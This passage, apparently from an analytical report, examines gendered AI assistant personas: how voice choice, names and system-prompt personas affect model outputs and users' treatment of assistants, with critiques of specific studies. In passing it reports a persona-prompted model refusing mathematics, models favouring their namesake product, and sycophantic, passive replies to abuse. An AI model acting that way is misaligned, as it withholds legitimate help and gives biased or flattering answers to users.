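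A non-human name is another easy option. People mostly called Google Assistant "it", but they still called the deliberately neutral "Miuu" "he" or "she". Kim is a human name, but the ratings of its male and female versions show that a neutral name has little effect when the voice is clearly male or female.

### Letting users choose

Since 2021, Apple has asked people to pick a Siri voice at set-up. There is a good argument for this. In *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser (2020) found no clear consensus on what the public wants from voice personas, so any single default will disappoint many people. They suggest letting users configure the assistant as one possible solution.

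When users choose the settings, the maker no longer decides that an assistant should be a woman, but users may still want one for the same reasons as before. A man who thinks secretaries should be female can pick a female voice, which matches his stereotype more reliably than a default would. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research in which people trusted male voice assistants more at work and female ones at home. If users could set a different voice for each place, some would probably reproduce this division.

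Apple doesn't seem to have published figures on which voices people pick. The nearest substitute is the survey in which Sam's developers asked 1,010 people which of three voices they preferred. Men overwhelmingly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one. Non-binary people favoured the non-binary voice, but less strongly. In a smaller study covered by De Cet and colleagues' review, 26 of 65 participants preferred an ambiguous voice to a gendered one.

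These answers suggest that many people want a voice like their own, which is a different motive from wanting a female servant. However, people's survey answers may not match the settings they choose on their phones. This pattern could also make the totals misleading. If every man chose a male voice and every woman a female one, Apple's figures would be almost perfectly balanced, even though everyone had a gendered assistant. Voice C raised the same problem with ratings instead of users.

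A menu without a default can still steer people. In the developers' survey, roughly a quarter to a third of respondents had no preference, and people like them will probably take whichever voice comes first. A company can deal with this by shuffling the order for each new user and playing a sample of every voice before asking them to choose. It could also include an ambiguous voice, which would give people the exposure Mohsenin and Munz think they need without forcing it on anyone.

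Giving users more voices to choose from also brings in identities other than gender, such as race. Mooshammer and Etzrodt mention research on two voices that Apple added to make Siri more ethnically diverse. Almost equal shares of listeners heard them as Black and as White, and the voices evoked racial stereotypes.

### Why companies keep gender

The main commercial argument for gendering products is that people become more attached to them. *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022) describes a series of studies by Martin and Mason, who also ran the research on Miuu. They began with 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Reviewers who called their vacuum "he" or "she" used more language expressing attachment than those who didn't.

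The reviews can't show that gender causes attachment, because people who already love their vacuum may be more likely to call it "she". Martin and Mason followed up with four studies of 1,013 people in total. In one, participants read about a new car that was female, male or genderless. Across the studies, people saw gendered products as more human and felt more attached to the ones they owned. They also thought about gender in more stereotypical terms.

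This is a reason to give a product a gender, but it doesn't explain why companies so often choose female. Sylvie Borau and colleagues offered an explanation in *The Most Human Bot* (2021), which found that people perceive female bots as more human than male ones. If customers prefer machines that seem human, a company guided only by sales will tend to choose a woman's voice, even if nobody there believes assistants ought to be women.

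Martin and Mason think the benefits go mainly to the companies, while society at large is harmed by stronger stereotypes. Gendered assistants would then be a bit like pollution, which a company has little reason to reduce on its own. But attachment to a product isn't the same as revenue, and the commercial case for gender looks weaker for some products than for others. The bank's customers were no less willing to use a chatbot with an abstract icon. A company that sells companionship would probably lose much more by removing gender, because its customers are paying for attachment.

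## Does a gendered persona change what a language model says?

Makers usually include an assistant's name and persona in the text given to the language model, so either can affect the assistant's answers as well as users' impressions of it.

### From a system prompt to an answer

An assistant built on a language model starts each conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions that users usually don't see. The software places these before the user's message, and the model continues the text, fitting each piece to what came before. If the system prompt begins "You are Julie, a cheerful receptionist", words that suit cheerful receptionists become more likely, because the model has learned patterns from text about such people. The most obvious change is in tone, as when Fadaei and colleagues told models to write in a masculine or feminine way. But the model may also raise different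 subjects, and if it writes out its reasoning before answering, the persona can influence that reasoning and therefore the conclusion.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives an extreme example. In its ordinary role, a Google model introduced itself as Gemma, a large language model. When the same model played an archivist called Lyra Silversong, it described adjusting its spectacles and smoothing its velvet robe before it gave its name.

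A prompt may give an assistant a name alone ("You are James"), a name with a stated gender ("You are James, a man"), or a full character with a history and a personality. With a name alone, the model has to infer the gender, and some names barely suggest one. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025), which used first names to signal the gender of AI players, kept only names that belong to one gender more than 99% of the time, a rule that would exclude "Kim". Stating the gender removes the doubt. A full character adds more than gender, so if a cheerful Julie and a blunt James give different advice, their personalities may be the reason.

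### Early tests of stated genders

Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, put sentences such as "I am a woman" in front of the prompts for two early chatbots, Blender and DialoGPT. They ran four tests, in which a reply failed if it was offensive, reacted positively to an insult about a group, reacted negatively to the idea that members of a group could do some job, or assumed the gender of someone in an occupation. The table gives the average percentage of replies that passed.

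| Persona | Blender | DialoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.3 | 77.4 |
| "I am a woman" | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| "I am a man" | 85.5 | 88.8 |
| "I am a non-binary person" | 84.5 | 89.1 |

Having a persona mattered far more than its gender. Most of Blender's improvement came from questions such as "What is the chef's name?" Without a persona, Blender replied that it didn't know "his name", whereas with one it replied that it didn't know the chef but was not a good cook itself. The second reply passed the test because Blender talked about itself instead, so it is little evidence that Blender became less biased about chefs.

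In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested how personas affect reasoning. They assigned 19 personas to four models and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as law, physics and programming. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. It often refused to do mathematics, giving its disability as the reason, but denied that disability affects mathematical ability when the researchers asked directly. Asking a model about a stereotype is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will apply that stereotype.

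The effects of gender were much smaller. On ChatGPT-3.5, neither "a man" nor "a woman" scored significantly below "a human", and the woman persona scored highest of all 19 personas. On Llama-2, an open model from Meta, scores differed between personas in the gender group on more than half of the question sets, though that group also included transgender and non-binary personas.

The prompts' wording probably made the effects larger than they would be in a real product. One of the three instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to guess what such a person knows. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions barely helped. *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (2023) tried 162 personas and found that harmful replies varied with the persona in all four systems it tested, including ChatGPT.

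### Newer models

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, studied the effect of personas on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. In one test, the agent had to find and move objects in a simulated home. GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 108% of its usual level when the prompt gave it a female persona, 112% with a non-binary persona and 88% with a male persona. Cao and colleagues attribute the male persona's lower rate to a stereotype about men and housework.

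The test had too few tasks to support that conclusion. Every reported score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests there were 50 tasks. If so, the agent completed 26 without a persona, 28 as a woman, 29 as a non-binary person and 23 as a man. The five-task gap between the female and male personas could easily be chance.

The comparison with "no persona" is also flawed because the researchers assigned each persona by adding an opening exchange in which the model agreed to help, and the baseline had no such exchange. In a card game, all six racial and regional personas lowered the scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, so the opening exchange may explain some of the drop. The effects were otherwise inconsistent across models. Playing as a White person raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 71.2 to 77.0 but cut Qwen3's from 61.7 to 37.9.

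Other recent work suggests that personas affect judgement more than knowledge. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions differed by only 2.2% between gender personas, while a measure of trustworthiness differed by 10.8%. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites similar research by Levy and colleagues. They found that giving a model a gender could shift its judgements while its core outputs stayed stable, a shift that a test counting only correct answers would miss.

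But a persona doesn't always change a model's judgements. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that personas did little to change how models reasoned, and that different personas mostly led to the same answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites work in which expert personas, such as "You are a doctor", helped with some kinds of task but made models worse at retrieving facts.

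Nobody seems to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Based on existing evidence, telling a current model that it is a woman or a man probably has little effect on its factual answers. It could affect the model's advice more, but researchers have tested that much less.

### Full characters

Companion apps give their models a relationship as well as a gender. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) had older Llama models play romantic partners and choose emotions in response to abusive or controlling behaviour. Male personas chose anger more often than female or neutral ones. But the "boyfriend" persona chose anger less often than the "husband" persona and chose hurt more often, so the type of relationship mattered too. In the abusive situations, the gender-neutral persona chose stereotypically female emotions most often and the female persona chose them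 least often, so calling a persona neutral evidently doesn't make its answers neutral.

Gender can also affect answers through the personality that designers attach to it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* describes a team whose event-hosting agent had a male voice. When a colleague asked for a female alternative, the team proposed a separate character with its own personality, but recognised that it might be warmer and more deferential than the male one. The paper cites evidence that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more inclined to flatter, so a warmer female character could also be less reliable.

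The largest recent experiment on gender and personality is Kumar, Gautam and colleagues' *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (April 2026), in which six models wrote 23,400 short first-person stories. Each prompt gave the model the role of a worker in India, such as a nurse or a carpenter, and asked for a document from the job, such as a patient report. Half of the 50 occupations were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Most prompts gave the worker a gender and a high or low level of one of nine personality traits. Three of these, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, are known as the Dark Triad. For comparison, 150 of each model's stories in each language came from prompts that specified no personality, and a third of those prompts specified no gender either.

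The researchers scored the stories by cosine similarity, much as Abercrombie and colleagues had scored assistants' vocabulary, but with a vector s for each sentence instead of each word. The reference points, M and F, were the averages for sentences built from stereotypically male and female words:

bias = cos(s, M) − cos(s, F)

A positive score means the sentence is closer to the male stereotypes. Each story's score is that of its most extreme sentence. The table gives the percentage of stories with a positive score.

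| Model | English, no personality | English, with personality | Hindi, no personality | Hindi, with personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.3 | 64.9 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.0 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mixtral | 55.3 | 55.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 32.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 56.3 |
| Falcon Mamba | 39.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 59.4 |

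Personas moved the scores towards the stereotypes of their own gender, and male personas moved them further than female ones. Several personality traits had a larger effect than gender, but all of these effects were small. For male personas, the average score for each trait lay between −0.033 and 0.042 in every model and language, while the scores of individual stories had a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.05.

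In Kumar and colleagues' English results, male personas with low psychopathy, whom the prompt described as self-controlled and considerate, scored at least as male as those with high psychopathy in all six models. This casts doubt on their conclusion that Dark Triad traits amplify male stereotypes.

The word lists are also a problem. The English list for men includes "cheat", "deceive" and "bully", so a story about a manipulative worker may score as male because it is about manipulation. The Hindi lists contain the masculine and feminine forms of "went" and "came", so the Hindi scores may partly reflect grammar rather than stereotypes.

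Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories in each language. They judged the story prompted with a personality description to be more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality descriptions bring out stereotypes. It doesn't validate the score, because the researchers compared the judgements with the type of prompt, not with the scores.

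Some stories show the effect more clearly than the averages do. Llama 3.3 wrote as a highly psychopathic domestic worker in both a female and a male version. The woman secretly sold her employer's cooking oil and planned to upset the family's stomachs, while the man ordered biryani at their expense and boasted about showing them who was boss. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

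The experiment tested stories about workers, not the advice an assistant gives users. A model that uses stereotypes when asked to write a carpenter's inner thoughts may still explain a mortgage the same way whether it is named James or Julie.

### What models have learned about gender itself

Kumar and colleagues took the categories "male" and "female" as given. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, argue that an audit should also examine how a model represents gender itself. A developer can weaken the link between "woman" and "nurse" and still leave a model that represents everyone as either a man or a woman, depending on their body. They base their argument on the philosopher Judith Butler's claim that language helps to create such categories as well as describe them. They cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of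 which treated gender as binary.

They tested 16 open models by measuring how likely each was to finish a sentence in a particular way. One of their measures compares the same ending after two matched openings:

log P("a woman" | "The person who has estrogen is") − log P("a woman" | "The person who has testosterone is")

The result is 0 if the hormone makes no difference. If the two probabilities are 2% and 0.5%, the result is log 4, or about 1.4.

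The models mostly matched men with male sex characteristics and women with female ones, and larger models did so more strongly. A combined score rose from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, one of the largest. That score partly reflects how rare some words are, because a model that gives "genderqueer" a low probability in every sentence also scores higher. The matched comparison, which avoids this problem, also showed a more consistent link in larger models.

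No model rated a term such as "nonbinary" or "genderfluid" as the most likely ending. One model, T5-3B, rated all such terms less likely than random nouns such as "windscreen". The models also associated these identities with mental illness more than with physical illness.

These were pre-trained models, not finished assistants, so the results don't show how a product would answer. They still matter for designers who want a persona that is neither male nor female, because such a persona depends on what the model has learned about people described that way, which may be very little or mostly about illness.

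### Does a product's own name matter?

A system prompt such as "You are Claude" or "You are Alexa" gives the assistant a name without stating a gender. No published study seems to have tested whether the gender people associate with such a name changes the assistant's answers. The closest experiments are about favouritism.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of two AI products. They used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which doesn't add the usual system prompt. With no name given, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 53% of its answers, which is close to chance. This rose to 94% when one added line identified the model as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a product the researchers invented. Mentioning the name wasn't enough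 to produce the effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" didn't work the same way as "You are ChatGPT".

The name also affected practical judgements, though much less. The models rated job candidates who had praised one AI product and dismissed another. Under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. Under the name Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 comparisons of candidates and software, the models significantly favoured their assigned namesake.

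A product name in a system prompt can change answers, at least when the question involves that product. This doesn't show that an assistant named "Alexa" would give different career advice from one named "James". *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details such as names or colours often lowered performance, even in the largest models. This suggests that names matter more broadly, but lower performance doesn't by itself show a gendered difference. A swap test could look for one by asking the same questions under a product name, a man's name, a woman's name, an invented name and no name.

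### Could assistant training drown out the name?

A single word in the prompt may hardly matter, because makers train their models extensively to behave as one particular assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that the default assistant persona corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces text, so a model can have a measurable "assistant" state that doesn't depend on a new description each time. But the paper calls the model's position along this direction "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting could move a model away from the assistant persona, and some ordinary conversations did so gradually, though a bare name is a much weaker influence than either.

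Training may also change what a model associates with its name. A model trained to be Claude probably associates the word "Claude" much more with an AI system than with men called Claude. A company that builds a "Julie" on someone else's model can't count on this. Even with the original name, training doesn't always make a model identify itself correctly. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

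A product name alone probably has little or no gendered effect on most replies. Over a longer conversation, though, a user who thinks of an assistant called Julie as a woman may write to it as one, and those messages become part of the text the model continues. An experiment that uses only single-question conversations would miss any effect this has on the replies.

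## Do people treat the same assistant differently when its gender changes?

People often do, but they don't always treat the female version worse. In recent experiments, people cooperated more with partners labelled female, but gave a female avatar less money for the same work and were harsher on female AI managers who didn't award them a bonus. In other experiments, people treated both versions alike.

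### Cooperation

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma for points worth real money. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each scores 70 points, and if both defect, each scores 30. If only one cooperates, the defector scores 100 and the cooperator gets the lowest score. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the partner does, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

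Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the last eight, they saw a label showing the partner's type (human or AI bot) and gender identity (male, female, non-binary or fluid, or none). These partners were fictitious, and a program chose their moves at random, so only the labels differed.

People may defect to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, or because they don't trust the partner to cooperate. To tell these motives apart, Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants to predict each partner's choice.

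The table gives percentages of rounds. The last three columns combine human and AI partners and are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Partner's label | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected cooperation | Exploited partner | Exploited partner when expecting cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 62.2 | 55.0 | 73 | 20 | 28 |
| Male | 39.1 | 40.3 | 40 | 11 | 28 |
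| Non-binary | 52.5 | 47.5 | 66 | 22 | 34 |
| No gender | 49.0 | 48.5 | 61 | 19 | 31 |

Bazazi and colleagues emphasise that people exploited female-labelled AI. Of participants' defections against female partners, 49% were exploitative, compared with 18% against male partners. But the last column shows that when participants expected cooperation, they exploited female and male partners equally often, in 28% of rounds. This suggests that they exploited female partners more often overall because they expected them to cooperate more often. The calculation includes human partners, so it could hide a difference among the bots.

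The female label was also an advantage overall. A bot that always defected would have averaged 68.5 points per round if labelled female, but only 58.2 if labelled male. Women cooperated with the female bot in 61% of rounds and with the male bot in 44%. For men, the figures were 48% and 36%.

Participants cooperated with bots nearly as often as with humans, but exploited them in about 21% of rounds, compared with 15% for humans. Cooperation was significantly lower with the bot than with the human only for female partners (p = 0.038). This was one of four such comparisons, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract says that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male humans, but its results section says that distrust was most common towards male humans.

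The cover story may have made the labels more influential than a product's name would be. Participants read that the bots had learned by watching people play and had then chosen a gender "based on their experience with the game". The story therefore presented a bot's gender as a clue to how it would play. People who think women cooperate more could reasonably expect the same of a bot that had decided it was female. Alexa users have no such reason to treat the name as information about the software.

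Participants also saw all eight labels in quick succession, which made the differences easy to notice, whereas most people who use an assistant see only one version of it.

### Money for the same work

In a University of Limerick study published in 2026, 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with help from AI assistants, then divided real money between themselves and the assistant. The assistants included a text chatbot, a desk robot and a human-like avatar, either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. Both avatars ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Monitor's *Ljudje bi za »moško« umetno inteligenco plačali več kot za »žensko«* (2026).

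Participants paid Johanna, the female AI agent, significantly less than Johan, the male one, but didn't trust her significantly less or give her significantly less credit for the work. Both women and men paid Johanna less, according to the paper as quoted in Tilo's *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (2026).

News reports disagree about the size of the gap. Tilo writes that Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, while Bhutia (2026), in *AI Gender Bias*, writes that Johan received 10.25% more than Johanna. These can't both be right, because if Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan, he received 11.4% more than she did.

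Both appear to be wrong, judging by the amounts. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, reports that participants had 4 Swiss francs to divide and gave Johanna 42 centimes less on average. If that were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have received about 4.10 francs, more than the whole pot. The 10.25% is therefore almost certainly a share of the pot (42 centimes is 10.5% of 4 francs, and rounding could explain the difference). The gap relative to Johan's pay must then be larger than the figure in the headlines. For example, if Johan received half the pot, Johanna received 1.58 francs, or 21% less.

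Loupia also reports that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna. No one worked with both, so participants couldn't compare the two and even out the payments. This makes the result stronger evidence about ordinary products.

The study's main weakness is that it had only one avatar of each gender. Participants found Johanna less human-like than Johan, and they paid both avatars more than the desk robot, so they may have paid Johanna less because her avatar was less lifelike. Borau and colleagues found the opposite pattern in human-likeness, so Johanna's low score may well reflect how she was drawn or animated. Repeating the study with several avatars of each gender, matched for human-likeness, would help to settle this.

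Participants said in interviews that they had no preference for a male or a female AI, and they may have meant it. People in the 1997 tutoring experiment also insisted that the computer's voice had made no difference to them. The equal ratings and unequal money also resemble the James and Julie result, where only the price differed. People lose nothing by giving two assistants the same score, but dividing money forces them to decide how much an assistant's help was worth, so experiments that rely on ratings may miss some unequal treatment.

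Female personas don't always get less money in such experiments. In *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), a robot asked museum visitors for a donation. Men were more likely to give when it had a female voice, while women showed little preference. People may apply different stereotypes to a donation, which is a favour to whoever asks, than to a payment like Johanna's, which was closer to a wage.

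### An AI that makes decisions about people

Assistants usually follow instructions, but some AI systems now evaluate workers or interview job applicants. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) tested how people react when such a system decides against them.

In the experiment, 556 US adults worked in teams of three to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects, a task with no obvious right answer. Each team was told that a manager would give its best player a £0.50 bonus. The manager was introduced as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. There was actually no manager, and software chose the winner at random. Before and after the game, participants rated managers from 0 to 10 for trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and said how willing they would be to work with one.

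At the start, the manager's gender made little difference, and average ratings were around 7. People who won the bonus then raised their ratings, and male managers gained the most. People who didn't win lowered theirs, most sharply for female AI managers. The differences between managers were statistically significant on all four ratings among men who hadn't won, but not among women who hadn't won.

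This is some evidence that people blame a female AI more for bad news, but it's weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Each of the six kinds of manager had only about 93 participants. About 62 of them didn't win, and around 30 of those were men. The test Cui and Yasseri used for the men shows that the six managers weren't all rated equally, but not which ones differed. The four ratings also measure similar things, so they don't count as four separate confirmations.

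Cui and Yasseri also used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It compared every group with people who had won a bonus from a male human manager. Participants who hadn't won a bonus under a female AI manager rated their manager significantly lower than that group did. But the two groups differ in whether they won, whether the manager was human, and the manager's gender. A better test of gender would compare participants who didn't win under a female AI manager with those who didn't win under a male AI manager.

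People's opinion of their own work mattered as well. The researchers measured it as follows:

contribution = rating of oneself − average rating of the two teammates

Participants who scored high but didn't win judged both human and AI managers more harshly. Someone who feels cheated may look for reasons to blame the manager, and gender may be one of them.

People's reactions to an AI interviewer can also depend on how its race and sex compare with their own. In one experiment, 215 people were interviewed for a job by a photorealistic AI avatar that varied in race and sex, and then received a scripted rejection. According to a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML (2026)), people were more likely to blame bias when the avatar's race differed from their own. They rated avatars that matched them on only one characteristic, such as gender but not race, as less fair than avatars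 that matched on both or neither. Changing an interviewer from a man to a woman could therefore make it seem fairer to one applicant and less fair to another.

### Advice, persuasion and mistakes

DeAndrea (2026) found that when an AI gives information, femininity raises its credibility for some tasks and lowers it for others. In the 1997 tutoring experiment, the effect of a female voice also depended on the topic.

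Persuasion shows a similar pattern. In a telephone experiment with about 4,300 people, the gender of the AI's voice made no difference overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. Dividing results into enough groups will eventually produce a difference by chance, so this one is more convincing if the researchers predicted it in advance.

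Two smaller studies found that an assistant's gender had little effect on trust or perceived competence. In one, 179 people each saw a workplace assistant that was male, female or had no gendered features. People found the gendered versions more likeable and more competent, but the male and female versions did equally well. With about 60 people per version, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one.

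The other study tested voice assistants that gave health guidance. Participants trusted a younger male voice more than a younger female voice or an older male voice. The voice's effect was small, and the study found no consistent bias against women or older people. The older male voice had no advantage, but a company that tested only the two younger voices might have concluded that users trust men more.

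An assistant's gender may matter more when something goes wrong. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), Mahmood and Huang had 40 people use assistants that made mistakes and then either apologised or offered compensation. The voices were feminine, masculine or ambiguous. Men preferred an apologetic assistant with a feminine voice to one with a masculine voice. They also interrupted the assistants more often than women did, regardless of the voice's gender.

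The men's preference for feminine apologies depended on the assistant's gender, which suggests that they expected apologies to come from women. The interruptions depended only on the user's gender, so changing the voice wouldn't have reduced them. Mahmood and Huang think an ambiguous voice could reduce gender bias, but 40 people divided among three voices is a very small sample for testing this.

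### When a female assistant helps

Some of the differences favour female assistants and also benefit their users. In one experiment on mixed teams, women took part more when the team's AI had a female voice. If that holds in real meetings, a company that chooses a male assistant to avoid the female-helper stereotype could make it slightly harder for women to speak up.

People may also try less hard with a male assistant than with a female one. In an online game with more than 72,500 participants, people solved search problems alone or with a companion. They played less intensely with a companion than alone, and a masculine-looking AI companion reduced their effort further. The sample was far larger than in any other experiment described here, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a sample that large can also reveal differences too small to matter.

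In a survey of 169 people and a behavioural experiment with 130, participants were more willing to take on a challenging task alongside a female robot than a male one. This may be because people feel less judged by a female helper. If so, the benefit depends on a stereotype, and designers may have to choose between motivating users and avoiding that stereotype.

Cui and Yasseri also cite research in which customers were more satisfied with female service robots than with male ones, and other work in which people found female AI more acceptable in healthcare. People already associate these roles with women, so the findings give companies a reason to choose a female persona for the jobs where it is most stereotypical.

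### Insults and sexual comments

People often quote percentages for how much abuse assistants receive, but these come from different products and count different things.

UNESCO's 2019 report on voice assistants popularised one of the best-known figures, that at least 5% of interactions were "unambiguously sexually explicit". The figure came from Robin Labs, which made an assistant for drivers, and describes only its own users. The company's founder thought the true share was much higher because software often misses suggestive remarks. Articles about Siri and Alexa often cite the figure, although it doesn't cover either assistant.

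In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser report that about 4% of people's conversations with their chatbot, built for Amazon's contest for university teams, were sexually explicit. The Robin Labs figure is similar, but it is a share of interactions, so the two can't be compared directly. For example, if each conversation contains 20 messages and 4% of conversations contain one sexual message, only 0.2% of messages are sexual.

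The developer of the chatbot Mitsuku, which had a female persona, gave a much higher estimate of around 30%. That figure was a share of messages rather than conversations, and it included swearing and sex talk as well as abuse. Swearing isn't always directed at the chatbot, so the figure is a poor estimate of harassment. People also go to an entertainment chatbot to see what it will say, so it probably attracts more provocation than an app that gives directions.

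None of these figures shows that assistants receive abuse because they seem female, since none compares the same assistant with a male version. *The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (Silvervarg et al., 2012) made that comparison using embodied conversational agents (ECAs), which have a visible body or face. Students played a maths game in which they could chat with a character that looked female, male or androgynous. They abused the female character the most, the androgynous one less and the male one the least.

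This is much better evidence that gender matters, but it comes from students chatting with a cartoon character in a classroom game, so it doesn't show how adults treat a modern assistant. A company could test that by giving new users a male or a female voice at random and counting how many people in each group sent an abusive message in their first month. Counting people as well as messages would prevent a few very abusive users from dominating the result.

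### How much depends on the task

The experiments make more sense if "female" leads people to expect several different things. People expect women to be cooperative, which helped the female bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They may also expect women to have less authority, which could explain why a female AI manager lost more goodwill when it denied someone a bonus. A telephone voice that argued against a stereotype was less persuasive because it contradicted what listeners expected.

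Johanna's lower pay is harder to explain this way. Helping with office work is a stereotypically female role, so if people only punished women for leaving their expected role, Johanna would face no penalty. People may instead see women's work as worth less, even when they think it is just as good, which would also explain the lower price for Julie. But it is easy to find a stereotype that fits almost any result after the fact, so researchers need to test these explanations by predicting the results of new experiments.

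One such experiment would have a male or female version of the same assistant either help participants with a task or decide which of them deserved a bonus. If role matters, the difference in how participants treat the male and female versions should change with the role. The existing evidence on different roles comes from separate experiments, whose results could differ because they used different participants, avatars or measures.

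The strongest effects may also receive the most attention. The finding that an avatar earns less because it looks female makes headlines around the world, which a finding of equal earnings probably wouldn't. The studies by Bazazi and colleagues and by Cui and Yasseri also share an author, Taha Yasseri, so other groups should repeat them before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

### Is a label enough, and does removing it help?

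A label alone can change people's behaviour. Bazazi and colleagues' participants saw only an icon and a few words, yet their cooperation rate was 15 percentage points higher with the female bot than with the male one. In the James and Julie experiment, a name was enough to change the estimated price.

But participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma knew almost nothing else about the bot, since they never spoke to it or saw how it had played before. Someone who has used an assistant for months knows whether it gives good answers, and that knowledge may influence them more than its name. In the modern tutoring experiment, by contrast, students spent time learning from male and female voices and rated them alike.

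Removing the gender doesn't reliably remove the difference in treatment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated with the bot with no gender in 48.5% of rounds, about halfway between the male and female bots. The androgynous character in the maths game also fell between the other two. These results suggest that replacing an assistant's female label with a neutral one would reduce both abuse and cooperation.

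The results were different for AI managers. Among people who hadn't won the bonus, the AI of unspecified gender received significantly lower ratings than the reference group, as did the female AI. This gives little reason to think that a gender-neutral design, which Cui and Yasseri suggest exploring to reduce bias, would protect an AI manager from blame. It also fits poorly with the idea that people assume an AI is male by default, because participants who pictured the unspecified AI as a man should have treated it more like the male AI.

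"No gender" meant something different in each case. The managers had no stated gender, whereas the bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma explicitly said they didn't identify with one. That statement is itself an identity marker, because people use the same words about themselves. Bazazi and colleagues' participants also played one round with a bot that had no gender label, but it was always one of the first two rounds, so comparing it with the later ones wouldn't be fair.

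Economists have designed an investment game that would allow a cleaner comparison. Players can search for information themselves, which costs money, or delegate the search to an assistant, which is free but leads to a less profitable choice. Each player is given one of six assistants, either human or virtual and either male, female or genderless, for all 20 rounds. The assistant searches at 60% intensity in half the rounds and 80% in the other half, and players know which intensity applies.

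Because the players know how good the assistant is, they have less reason to judge its ability by its gender. The human versions show whether any difference is specific to machines. The design also includes a manipulation check, which would show whether players had assumed the genderless assistant was a man or a woman.

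## Does a gendered assistant change what people believe about women and men?

There is little evidence that a gendered assistant changes what people believe about women and men, but little research could have detected such a change. The few experiments that measured people's beliefs about gender found little or no effect, and none followed people through months of use.

### The argument in UNESCO's report

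The concern became widely known through the EQUALS Skills Coalition's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), which UNESCO produced with the coalition and Germany. The title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which the report considered flatter but just as submissive. Its argument has four steps:

1. Companies give most assistants a woman's name, voice and personality.
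2. These assistants do as they are told, and respond to abuse with a joke or an evasion.
3. Users come to associate women with obedience and with putting up with abuse.
4. Users apply this association to real women.

Abercrombie and colleagues write that young, subservient female personas can lead to misogynistic behaviour in the real world, especially as assistants become more human-like. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024), a research proposal, makes the more cautious claim that such assistants "might inadvertently encourage" users to be more dominant towards women over time.

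In its announcement of a 2019 report, the education website GCED Clearinghouse wrote that the vast majority of assistants were female "in name, sound of voice and 'personality'". This is less true now that Apple has dropped its default voice and Google names voices after stars.

The journalist Leah Fessler tested how Siri, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home responded to verbal abuse, and all four were passive, according to *The Digital Mirror* (2025). The paper suggests this may be partly due to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to be too agreeable. That explanation seems more relevant to current assistants than to the ones Fessler tested, whose makers wrote many of their replies by hand.

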